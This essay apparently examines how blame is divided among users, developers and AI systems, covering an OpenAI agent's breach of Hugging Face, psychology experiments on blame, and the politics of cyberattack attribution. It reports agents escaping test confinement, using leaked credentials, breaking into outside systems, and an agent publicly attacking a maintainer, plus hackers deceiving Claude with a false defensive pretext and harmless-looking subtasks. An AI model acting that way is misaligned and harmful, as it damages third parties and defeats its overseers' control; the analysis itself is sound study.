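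OpenAI could have been careless without committing a crime. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the breach to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988 as an experiment, and it disabled thousands of computers. The courts convicted him because he had meant to get into computers without permission, even though he had not meant to do damage. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly noted that the law requires a person to hack "knowingly", but also called OpenAI "completely reckless".

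A milder version of the accident account blames the design of the test. *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, by the computer scientist Newport, argues that nothing surprising happened. A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns the text into actions. OpenAI asked this system to break into computers, and it did. ExploitGym's creators had already noticed that models often ignored the suggested flaw and found another way in. Newport blames the confinement, and Jake Williams, a security specialist, likewise called the breach a control failure. Wijk and colleagues later pointed to another defect. They cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents towards cheating.

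OpenAI disclosed the events of May after Newport wrote, and they weaken Newport's argument. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to break through the restriction that kept it off the internet, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. By 26 May, agents had got online by similar means. The behaviour was therefore not limited to hacking tests, although impossible tasks seem to have triggered it in both cases. Better test design would help, but ordinary users also assign impossible tasks by mistake, and they would not want an agent to respond by breaking into somebody's server.

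Some people concluded that the affair was advertising. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The suspicion had some basis. OpenAI's announcement presented the breach as a partnership between the two companies and emphasized how capable the models were. Hutchins called the announcement publicity first and an apology second. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, observed that the affair made both companies look good.

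If "stunt" means that OpenAI staged the breach, Hugging Face would have had to take part, as Willison pointed out. It would also have had to make a false police report and publish a wrong guess about the culprit five days before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI would then have had to follow its advertisement with a report full of alarms that its own staff had misjudged. The weaker claim, that OpenAI described a real failure in flattering terms, is much easier to believe, but it concerns the press release and gives no reason to doubt the break-in.

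Others objected to describing the AI as having motives. Users of the social network Bluesky told Platformer's columnist that a program has no intent, that the only intent came from the prompt, and that the models were echoing hacker stories in their training data. Newport also calls the idea of malicious intent in a language model nonsensical. The best argument for this view is that talk of what the AI "wanted" can shield from blame the managers who let it run unattended. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, read OpenAI's announcement as a message that the model was to blame and the company was not.

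All of this is compatible with the rogue AI account, which requires only that no human ordered what the system did. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended, a claim about behaviour that requires no theory of machine minds. A reader of Newport's essay likewise replied that an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal can do great harm without malice. Platformer noted that if science fiction in the training data did prompt the attack, that is a reason to worry more.

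The word "intent" also caused a simpler confusion about whose intent was meant. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed "there was no malicious intent". He was talking about OpenAI's staff, but a reader could easily take the remark as a verdict on the models, or as a reason to hold nobody responsible.

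### Other incidents that year

OpenAI's review found smaller cases. In May, agents on an unrelated project had used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and in other tests models had got into a few more outside accounts. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These disclosures make it even less plausible that the July breach was a stunt by OpenAI, and harder to treat it as one company's bad luck. They do not settle whether the models or the companies are mainly at fault, because competing developers could have trained similar tendencies into their models and could also have skipped the same precautions.

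In February 2026, people had disagreed about whether a human had ordered an AI agent's actions, a question that OpenAI's records later settled for the July breach. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered code to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice against AI, and news reports said that a bot had bullied a human. Sceptics suspected that the agent's owner had written the post or asked for it.

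The owner eventually came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh, but had given it standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. Outsiders had little evidence beyond the owner's word. Even if the denial was true, it is unclear whether an agent told to be combative is acting without orders when it picks a fight. The rogue AI and misuse explanations overlap here, and even a complete log would not entirely separate them.

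In the other contrasting case, people believed an account of a rogue AI, although the event had never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the United States Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy missile sites. In his account, a human operator had to approve each strike, and the drone killed the operator because it lost points when the operator sometimes refused. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

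News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force then denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The episode is evidence against the expectation that the public would overlook a rogue AI in favour of a more familiar cause. Many readers immediately believed one officer's account of a rogue AI because it matched what they had already heard about AI. Three years later, in a real case of a rogue AI, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was human even though it had a log of 17,000 events.

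## How people divide causation between a user, a developer and an AI

After OpenAI's confession, people who accepted the same facts about the Hugging Face breach still blamed different parties for it. Psychologists study how people assign blame by giving them invented stories in which the facts are certain. The results suggest how much people would still disagree about a disaster once everybody knew what had happened.

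### Why people pick one cause

Most experiments on how people select causes have used chains of events that involve only humans. People tend to pick the last event before the harm. When one person orders an attack and another carries it out, people generally regard the attacker as the cause. They also look for someone who broke a rule. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, the preference for the last event almost disappears if an earlier person broke a rule and the later one did not. For example, people might blame a landlord who illegally disconnected a smoke alarm rather than the tenant whose toaster later caught fire. People also give more weight to an act if it was deliberate or if the person could have foreseen the result.

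A burglar who smashes a window meets all of these tests. In the invented power failure, different parties could meet different tests. The AI agent opened the breakers, the engineer who misconfigured the relay may have broken a rule, and an extortionist, if there was one, meant to do harm.

### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado told British and American volunteers about a widely used AI that had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. A user, Henry Brown, had asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI had decided by itself that hacking was the best way. In the first study, 50 people rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses. The average rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for Brown. Blame ratings followed a similar pattern, averaging 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

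Intention and foresight came up in 26 per cent of participants' explanations of their ratings, autonomy in 20 per cent and broken rules in 18 per cent. The AI was also the last to act, but participants seem to have cared more that it chose the crime.

Four more studies, each with about 160 new participants, changed who did what. The table gives the average ratings for causality.

| What participants read | Brown | AI | Developer |
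|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | not mentioned |
| Brown asked for money; the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | not mentioned |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | not mentioned |
| The AI ordered the hacking; Brown did it | 84.4 | 56.3 | not mentioned |
| The AI asked for money; Brown chose hacking and did it | 92.7 | 27.4 | not mentioned |
| Brown ordered the hacking; the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
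| The AI chose hacking; the developer had not tested it properly | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Brown ordered the hacking; the AI had two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (tool) | not mentioned |
| The AI chose hacking; the AI had two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | not mentioned |

When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. This reverses the usual result for two humans. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because a human accomplice can refuse an order, whereas people may think of an AI as a tool with little choice. Blame ratings shifted even more than causality ratings. Brown's average blame rating fell from about 87 when he ordered the crime to 50 when he only asked for money, while the AI's rose from 47 to 74. A user whose AI has done harm therefore has a strong motive to deny ordering it, as the owner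 of MJ Rathbun did.

Giving the AI even more autonomy made no significant difference. In the version where it also chose the goal, Brown only mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign. The AI inferred that money would increase its own influence and targeted the bank. Writers on AI risk distinguish sharply between an AI that pursues a human's goal by terrible means and one that seeks power for itself, but these participants apparently did not when judging causes. With just over 50 people reading each version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Brown still scored 48, although he did little more than talk about his plans.

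The role-swap study found that people judged a human and an AI differently for the same act. An AI that chose to hack the bank scored 79.5 for causality, while a human who made the same choice scored 92.7. The gap in blame was wider when the hacker was following an order, with the human averaging 87 and the AI 47. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

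### Adding the developer

None of these stories mentioned the AI's developer. The fourth study added the developer to the story and tested two versions. In one, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked.

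Participants rated the developer at about 80 for causality in both versions, although it neither ordered nor wanted the hacking. When the AI chose the crime, the developer's causality rating did not differ significantly from the AI's, but participants blamed the developer more, at 82 against 68 for the AI. When Brown ordered the crime, participants thought the developer could foresee the losses better than he could. They may have assumed that a company knows what its product can do, while a criminal may not know whether his instruction will work.

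Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story lowered people's causality ratings for Brown but not for the AI. When the AI chose hacking, Brown's rating was 50.9 without a developer and 38.1 with one, while the AI's did not change significantly. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the participants came from two separate studies and read slightly different stories. Only those in the earlier study read that Brown wanted money for a political campaign, which may have made him seem more involved. In the first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor a developer, he scored 42.2, not far above 38.1. So leaving out the campaign could account for much of the apparent effect. The developer's high ratings do not depend on this comparison.

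The average ratings for Brown and the AI add up to about 130 without the developer, while the three ratings with the developer add up to about 193, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of causation. People can evidently blame a company heavily without excusing its AI, at least when a researcher asks about each in turn. They have less opportunity to do so when a news report names only one culprit.

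The last study described the AI as two components: a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model, so they again favored the last actor when both candidates were machines. Brown's rating dropped to 25. This story also omitted the campaign, but 25 is well below even the 42.2 in the first study, so describing the components probably did make him seem less important. Engineers who explain a real disaster component by component could unintentionally have the same effect.

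### What the participants did not have to argue about

Each story began by stating that investigations had confirmed the hack, and it explained who had chosen what. Carro and Lagnado did this so that doubts about the evidence would not affect the answers. After a real disaster, people argue about these facts. The experiments suggest how people would divide causation if they agreed on whether a human had given the order, but not whether they would agree. The participants also had no political stake in a fictional bank, and nobody in the stories died.

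People still disagreed to some extent. In the first study, Brown's causality ratings averaged 42, with a standard deviation of about 33 points. Individual answers were scattered across much of the scale, so the average does not show that people agreed he was a minor cause.

### Perceived autonomy

In many organisations a human formally approves what an AI has prepared, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), Liu and Li gave each of 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a legal decision that turned out badly. The AI either looked up documents for a human reviewer, drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change, or did most of the analysis while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors.

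As the AI did more, the average rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. These effects are large, with the version people read accounting for 39 per cent of the variation in the reviewer's ratings and 72 per cent in the AI's. But the versions changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so Liu and Li cannot tell which of these mattered. Their records also don't include a reason for leaving out 18 of their 318 candidates.

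These results suggest that if the invented power company had employed a supervisor to approve the agent's commands, the public would judge her partly by whether she could really have stopped them. A company that employed her mainly to take the blame might therefore fail to shift it to her.

Seeing an AI as autonomous might also make people more afraid of it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans about a fictional office assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on and stopped its calculations to read about the wind. In the first experiment, people who read this version saw AI in general as more harmful than did people who read about a Corion that could do nothing by itself. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard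 as small. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in perceived harm.

Autonomy did not significantly change support for bans on advanced AI in any experiment that tested it, although earlier research cited by Pauketat and colleagues found that describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research. The experiments show that people can be mildly uneasy about independent machines without demanding a stop to building them. However, the experiments did not ask about blame, and Corion had harmed nobody, so people might react differently to a machine that had killed someone.

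### Human-like language

A reporter can write that an AI attacked a power grid or that somebody's software did. Critics of human-like language about AI fear that it leads readers to blame the machine instead of its maker, and some early evidence supported them. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), people gave an art-making AI more responsibility when the researchers described it as an artist than as an artist's tool.

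Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether wording changes how people assign responsibility for harm involving an AI. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose cure for the common cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed the chatbot, and the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a 100-point scale.

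Petersen and Almor report that the human-like wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, and increased the AI's only among students with little experience of AI. However, the AI's average rating was 50 with the human-like wording and 49 without it. The company's was 72 with it and 69 without it, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the reported effect. The findings appear only in a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI, and that model explained roughly 12 per cent of the variation in the AI's ratings. The study is therefore weak evidence that human-like wording can protect a company from blame.

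The spread of the ratings is more informative. Sixteen students rated the AI's responsibility at 0, twelve at 50 and eleven at 100. They had all read much the same facts, and no party leader had given them an opinion to follow.

A larger experiment found little or no effect of wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages that described either chatbot technology or recommendation systems in human-like or neutral terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions on subjects such as jobs and safety testing. The researchers analysed 815 responses using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis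 than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data supported the hypothesis that wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility, and were inconclusive on the other.

The same team gave 97 of the participants articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers.

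Hou and colleagues had participants read general articles about AI and then answer questions about unrelated incidents. Petersen and Almor changed the description of the harmful event, which is closer to reading a headline after a disaster. Neither team could measure the effect of reading similar headlines for months. Still, wording had a far smaller effect in both experiments than Carro and Lagnado found when they changed who had chosen the crime. A company that wants to avoid blame would probably gain more from disputing who made the choice than from changing the verbs it uses.

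### Who answers for real incidents

Real incidents can show whether the parties that people consider responsible answer for the harm. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka studied 962 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. The database included tagged responses to 48 of them.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and operated the AI in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in 33 per cent of those with a response. Nobody knew who had built or operated the AI in 9.4 per cent of all incidents, but in 29 per cent of those with a response.

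These "responses" came mostly from victims, parents and lawmakers. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. Companies often blamed someone else when journalists or regulators pressed them for an answer. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of an inaccurate tool for predicting sepsis pointed out that hospitals could adjust it.

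The clearest public reaction came after AI-made nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated. Parents organised, the police investigated, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Nobody had publicly identified the culprit. Richards and colleagues suggest that people reacted because there was no legal remedy, but the victims' ages may explain the reaction just as well. About 80 per cent of the cases with no known developer or operator involved deepfakes, so the effect of an unknown culprit is hard to separate from the effect of this kind of harm. The database also covers mainly English-language news and depends heavily on a few editors, so its percentages do not describe AI incidents in general.

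### Does blaming the AI protect people?

Many scholars regard blaming an AI as scapegoating, which shifts blame from powerful people to a target that cannot object. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying "the system decided". The engineers who designed the system, the executives who bought it and the officials who allowed it could then escape scrutiny.

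Killoran and Park accept much of this objection in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (2026). They hold that an AI cannot be morally responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends, but that public blame is still a useful sign of what went wrong. If people say they don't understand how the system works, its makers may have explained it badly. If they complain that they could not overrule it, an institution may have given it too much authority. If they say that no system should ever be allowed to do what it did, the system has crossed a moral boundary, and a technical repair will not be enough. Investigators should trace each complaint to the people who made the relevant decisions.

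Their main example is a lawsuit that families of dead patients brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that the company used an algorithm with a 90 per cent error rate to refuse care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision and used the algorithm only as a guide. This defence is the opposite of what critics of scapegoating expect, which is that a company will blame its AI. A company may prefer to play down its AI's role when the AI's errors embarrass it.

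The bank experiments give the scapegoat objection only partial support. Participants who learned of the developer's negligence blamed the developer at least as much as the AI. But the researchers had told them about the negligence and then asked them to rate the developer by name. Participants in the earlier studies were neither told of any negligence nor asked about the developer, and they put most of the blame on the AI whenever it had chosen the crime. The danger of scapegoating therefore seems greatest when the public doesn't hear about the developer's conduct.

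Killoran and Park argue for their reply but do not test it. It works best when most complaints agree. If half the public condemned the AI after the power failure and the other half condemned the contractor who let it in, an investigator could learn something from both groups but could not tell from the complaints which failure mattered more. Someone would also have to be willing to trace the blame to its source, and an investigator employed by the AI's developer would have little reason to trace it to the developer's own executives.

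## How cyberattacks are attributed and who believes the attribution

In the bank experiments, participants knew from the start who had ordered the hacking, but victims of a real cyberattack seldom do. Investigators have to infer who was responsible from what the intruder left behind, and the public must then decide whether to believe them, usually without seeing all the evidence.

### From traces to an accusation

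After the hypothetical power failure, investigators would first examine the internet addresses the agent connected from, the software it used, the hours it was active and how it got the contractor's password. These technical traces can show how an intruder entered and what it did, but they rarely lead straight to a person because attackers usually route their attacks through other people's computers.

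Analysts would then compare the traces with those of known hacking groups. Security companies keep files on these groups and recognise them by habits, such as reusing a piece of code, renting servers from the same supplier or stopping work on the same public holidays. The comparison is reliable only if the earlier attributions were correct. It can also point to two different groups, as it did after the attack on Polish energy companies.

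Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, because they may have broken into the suspects' computers, intercepted their calls or recruited one of them. This is often the only evidence that connects a hacker with the official who gave the order, but it is also the evidence governments least want to publish.

Politicians then decide whether to accuse anyone. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this decision as a game in which the victim considers how sure it is of who attacked and whether it can punish them. Some governments decide not to act. According to *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024), American officials suspected al-Qaeda of bombing the warship USS Cole in 2000, but without certain proof, neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated.

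Governments that do accuse someone often look for allies to join them. *Re-ordering accountability* distinguishes four forms of joint accusation: national statements timed to coincide, endorsements by an alliance or regional body, shared technical warnings, and joint packages of action. An accusation from ten countries is harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda, but the countries haven't reached their findings independently if nine of them are relying on secret evidence from the tenth.

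Attackers can plant clues to mislead investigators. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it matched tools that North Korean hackers had used, but analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had copied that part to frame the North Koreans. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack. Such forgeries also make it easier for guilty states to dismiss genuine clues as planted.

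Secret evidence creates a different problem, which political scientists call the disclosure dilemma. A government that publishes its intelligence may lose the source, but if it doesn't publish, everyone else has to take its word. The accuser also usually has something to gain. A company looks less careless if a foreign spy agency stole its customers' records than if a teenager did. Security companies sell protection against the groups they name, and governments may welcome a reason to act against a rival.

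Some reported cyberattacks have no attacker. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* mentions a supposed major cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty right after an attack makes people depend on a few official accounts and blame familiar enemies, and that over time the same uncertainty encourages conspiracy theories.

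### Sony Pictures and the secret evidence

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its internal documents. They later demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. According to a timeline from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the group threatened "9/11 type attacks" if cinemas showed the film, and Sony halted its release. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible.

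Many security specialists doubted that North Korea had attacked Sony. Officials had at first spoken to reporters anonymously, and an article from the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that unnamed sources would not convince experts. In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, Schneier (2014) advised people to distrust tidy explanations until they knew more. The security company Norse suspected a former Sony employee. A reader who commented on Schneier's essay thought that American intelligence agencies had the most to gain from the affair.

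The foreign attack account and the insider theory were partly compatible, since a state can hire people outside its government to help. Fortune's *U.S. suspects North Korea had help attacking Sony Pictures* (2014) carried a Reuters report that American investigators thought North Korea had probably hired hackers from abroad.

The government released its evidence slowly. In January 2015, the FBI's director said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, which only North Koreans used. In 2018, prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer and set out the technical evidence at length. The sceptics had good reason to ask for more evidence in December 2014, but the later evidence supported the attribution.

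Most of the public blamed North Korea before that evidence appeared. In a CNN/ORC poll that GantNews reported, Americans regarded the incidents as acts of terrorism by North Korea, and 84 per cent had an unfavourable view of Kim. No prominent American politician had a reason to defend Kim, so neither party adopted the experts' doubts.

### The Democratic National Committee and the interested accusers

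In June 2016, the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party, disclosed that hackers had broken into its computers. CrowdStrike, a security company working for the committee, blamed two groups linked to Russian intelligence. The next day, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have acted alone. American prosecutors later concluded that Russian military intelligence officers had invented this person. In July, WikiLeaks published thousands of the committee's emails, just before the party's convention.

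The parties that accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016 had a stake in the accusation. The committee was trying to win a presidential election, the company that first named Russia was working for the committee, and a Democratic administration endorsed the finding a month before the vote. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, suggested that the hacker might be China or someone sitting on their bed. After Trump won, Republicans who accepted the attribution had to accept that a foreign government had interfered in the election their candidate had just won.

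Voters divided along party lines over whether US intelligence agencies could be sure who hacked the election. Couts, in *Nearly half of Americans unconvinced that U.S. knows Russia hacked the election*, reported a survey of 2,000 voters from December 2016. Only 29 per cent were nearly certain that the Russian government was responsible, and 46 per cent thought that the agencies could not be sure who was. Among Republicans, 63 per cent thought the agencies could not be sure, compared with 28 per cent of Democrats. Some of these doubters may still have considered Russia the most likely culprit, since the question was about how sure the agencies could be.

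Republican leaders were divided. The political science website Good Authority recounted that Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham called President Obama's sanctions a small price for Russia to pay, while Trump said the country should "move on". Voters first had to make up their minds long before prosecutors charged 12 Russian officers by name in 2018 and a Senate committee with a Republican majority endorsed the agencies' conclusion in 2020.

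### SolarWinds and a president who disagreed

In December 2020, investigators discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. According to Fortune (2021), as many as 18,000 customers may have received the code, though the spies exploited far fewer. Axios' *Blame game begins over massive SolarWinds hack* (2020) described a broad consensus that Cozy Bear was responsible. Cozy Bear is a group under Russia's foreign intelligence service and one of the two groups that CrowdStrike had named in 2016.

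President Trump questioned whether Russia was behind the SolarWinds hack. He complained on Twitter that the media always blamed Russia and were afraid to discuss "the possibility that it may be China" (The Moscow Times, 2021). His own secretary of state and attorney general both blamed Russia. On 5 January 2021, the FBI and three other agencies said in a joint statement that the hackers were probably Russian.

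In a YouGov poll of 1,500 adults conducted between 19 and 22 December, a plurality of Republicans blamed Russia, even though Trump had cast doubt on its responsibility. Most Republicans in the same poll did agree with Trump that fraud had changed the result of the presidential election. The share of Republicans who called Russia an enemy had also risen from 28 to 40 per cent in a month.

Trump's suggestion may have failed to persuade them because it was tentative, or because other senior Republicans contradicted it. Republicans also had less reason to resist the attribution than in 2016, because it did not cast doubt on an election their party had won. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a popular president's suggestion was not enough to make most supporters reject an attribution, even while they accepted a much larger claim about the election.

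### Spies who used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September and closed the accounts. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

The hackers had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

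If Anthropic was right, this case was both a misuse of Claude and a foreign attack. People may ask why Claude was so easy to fool if they hear it described as misuse, or what the government will do about China if they hear it described as a foreign attack.

Anthropic could see the instructions that the hackers gave their tool, which outsiders could not see and investigators of older attacks usually could not either. Security researchers, among them Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report lacked the addresses and file signatures that specialists normally publish so that others can look for the same intruder. The report also gave little evidence for blaming China. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else did. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with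 dubious studies to get its open-source competitors regulated out of existence.

Tentler's objection is less convincing after the Hugging Face breach, which makes it easy to believe that Claude did most of the work in the 2025 campaign. The breach has no bearing on whether China was behind that campaign. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its models were powerful, but it also admitted that spies had tricked Claude and that Claude had made things up. Those admissions make the report more credible about what Claude did, but evidence about who gave the orders is still missing.

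### Whom people believe

The gap between the parties in 2016 might reflect sincere disagreement about Russia or partisan cheerleading. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, tested this with two experiments on the American public. Their survey showed polarisation, especially over how much of a threat Russia posed in cyberspace. In the experiments, however, supporters of both parties reacted similarly when independent experts endorsed an attribution, and both responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. Leal and Musgrave concluded that the polarisation was superficial and looked more like cheerleading than sincere disagreement.

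The opposite result appeared when the experiment linked an attribution to a proposal for retaliation by Trump, who was then president. Democrats seemed to adjust their answers to avoid endorsing the proposal. When people are asked who carried out an attack, their answers may therefore depend on what they think of their political opponents' plans to respond. If a government names a culprit and announces a punishment on the same day, people who object only to the punishment may also doubt the attribution.

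Distrust of the intelligence agencies could also divide the parties in future. Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* found that party preference plays a significant role in how Americans judge the agencies' performance and respect for civil liberties. When the evidence for an attribution is secret, people have to rely on the word of these agencies.

### How sure people need to be

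Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler measured how much certainty people want before they support a response. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), they gave 2,025 Americans pairs of imaginary cyberattacks and asked which course of action they preferred. For example, intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 per cent certain that the United Kingdom was responsible for the other. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation.

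Public support for retaliation fell as certainty about who was responsible fell. According to Georgia Tech, the threshold for public support was about 60 per cent certainty, but it varied with the suspect. People gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than they did rivals, so at 50 per cent certainty they leaned more towards retaliating against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

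Wanting less additional proof before blaming a rival may be partly reasonable, since a rival is more likely than an ally to have attacked. But the scenarios already stated how certain the intelligence sources were, and those sources would presumably have considered the suspect's past behaviour. People who then lower their standard for a rival are counting its reputation twice.

A 2016 experiment that Sarah Kreps and Debak Das described in Good Authority seems at first to contradict this one. Between 26 and 29 December, they asked about 2,100 people on an online labour marketplace how the United States should respond to an imaginary Russian cyberattack on banks or nuclear power plants. Some read that Russia was "probably" involved and others that it was "almost certainly" involved. The wording made no appreciable difference to the retaliation participants supported.

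The two results may be compatible. The CIA uses "probably" for likelihoods of 63 to 86 per cent and "almost certainly" for 87 to 99 per cent. Both ranges are above the 60 per cent threshold, so respondents who understood the terms this way had enough certainty in either case. Respondents may also have found the terms hard to tell apart, in which case some of the effort officials put into choosing between them is wasted.

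When respondents read that both parties backed the attribution, support for each response (sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack or air strikes) rose by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Support for air strikes was about 32 points higher when the attack killed Americans than when it cost them money, but support for sanctions and for a retaliatory cyberattack hardly changed.

Researchers disagree about how much the harm from a cyberattack affects support for retaliation. A separate study by Leal and Musgrave, reported by The World (2022), also found that people wanted the harshest retaliation when an attack killed people, although support did not rise in a straight line with the damage. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), by contrast, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, and that the certainty and timing of the attribution mattered most. The responses each study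 asked about may explain part of the disagreement, since deaths had little effect in Kreps and Das's study except on support for air strikes.

### Divided on the culprit, agreed on the response

Kreps and Das found that the parties differed greatly in how they saw Russia but only slightly in how they wanted to respond. Two surveys after the SolarWinds attack found similar agreement about the response. Smeltz and Helm's *SolarWinds Hack* reported a survey of 1,021 adults for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in early 2021, and The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a poll of about 2,500 people. The table shows these results beside those of the 2016 poll about the Democratic National Committee.

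| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies cannot be sure who hacked the Democrats (Couts) | 28% | 63% | 35 points |
| Russia is unfriendly or an enemy (Good Authority) | about 85% | 53% | about 32 points |
| Would support sanctions after an imaginary Russian cyberattack (Good Authority) | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Would support air strikes after an imaginary Russian cyberattack (Good Authority) | 33% | 36% | 3 points |
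| Favour hacking Russian government computers over SolarWinds (Smeltz and Helm) | 48% | 46% | 2 points |
| Prefer some form of offensive retaliation over SolarWinds (The National Interest) | 46% | 43% | 3 points |

The questions about retaliation named the attacker, so these figures give only limited support to the hope that governments can act while the public disagrees about causes. Kreps and Das named Russia in every version of their story, and the SolarWinds surveys asked how to respond to Russia. A Republican who doubted that Russia had hacked the Democrats could still say what the country should do if Russia attacked a power plant. The surveys therefore show that the parties want similar responses once they accept the same account of an attack, but not whether they would still agree on a response if they disagreed about who was responsible.

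The agreement in 2016 may also have had a cause specific to Russia. In their own words, many respondents said they feared starting a third world war, and many mentioned Russia's nuclear weapons. People in both parties fear nuclear war, and that fear could have outweighed their different feelings about Russia.

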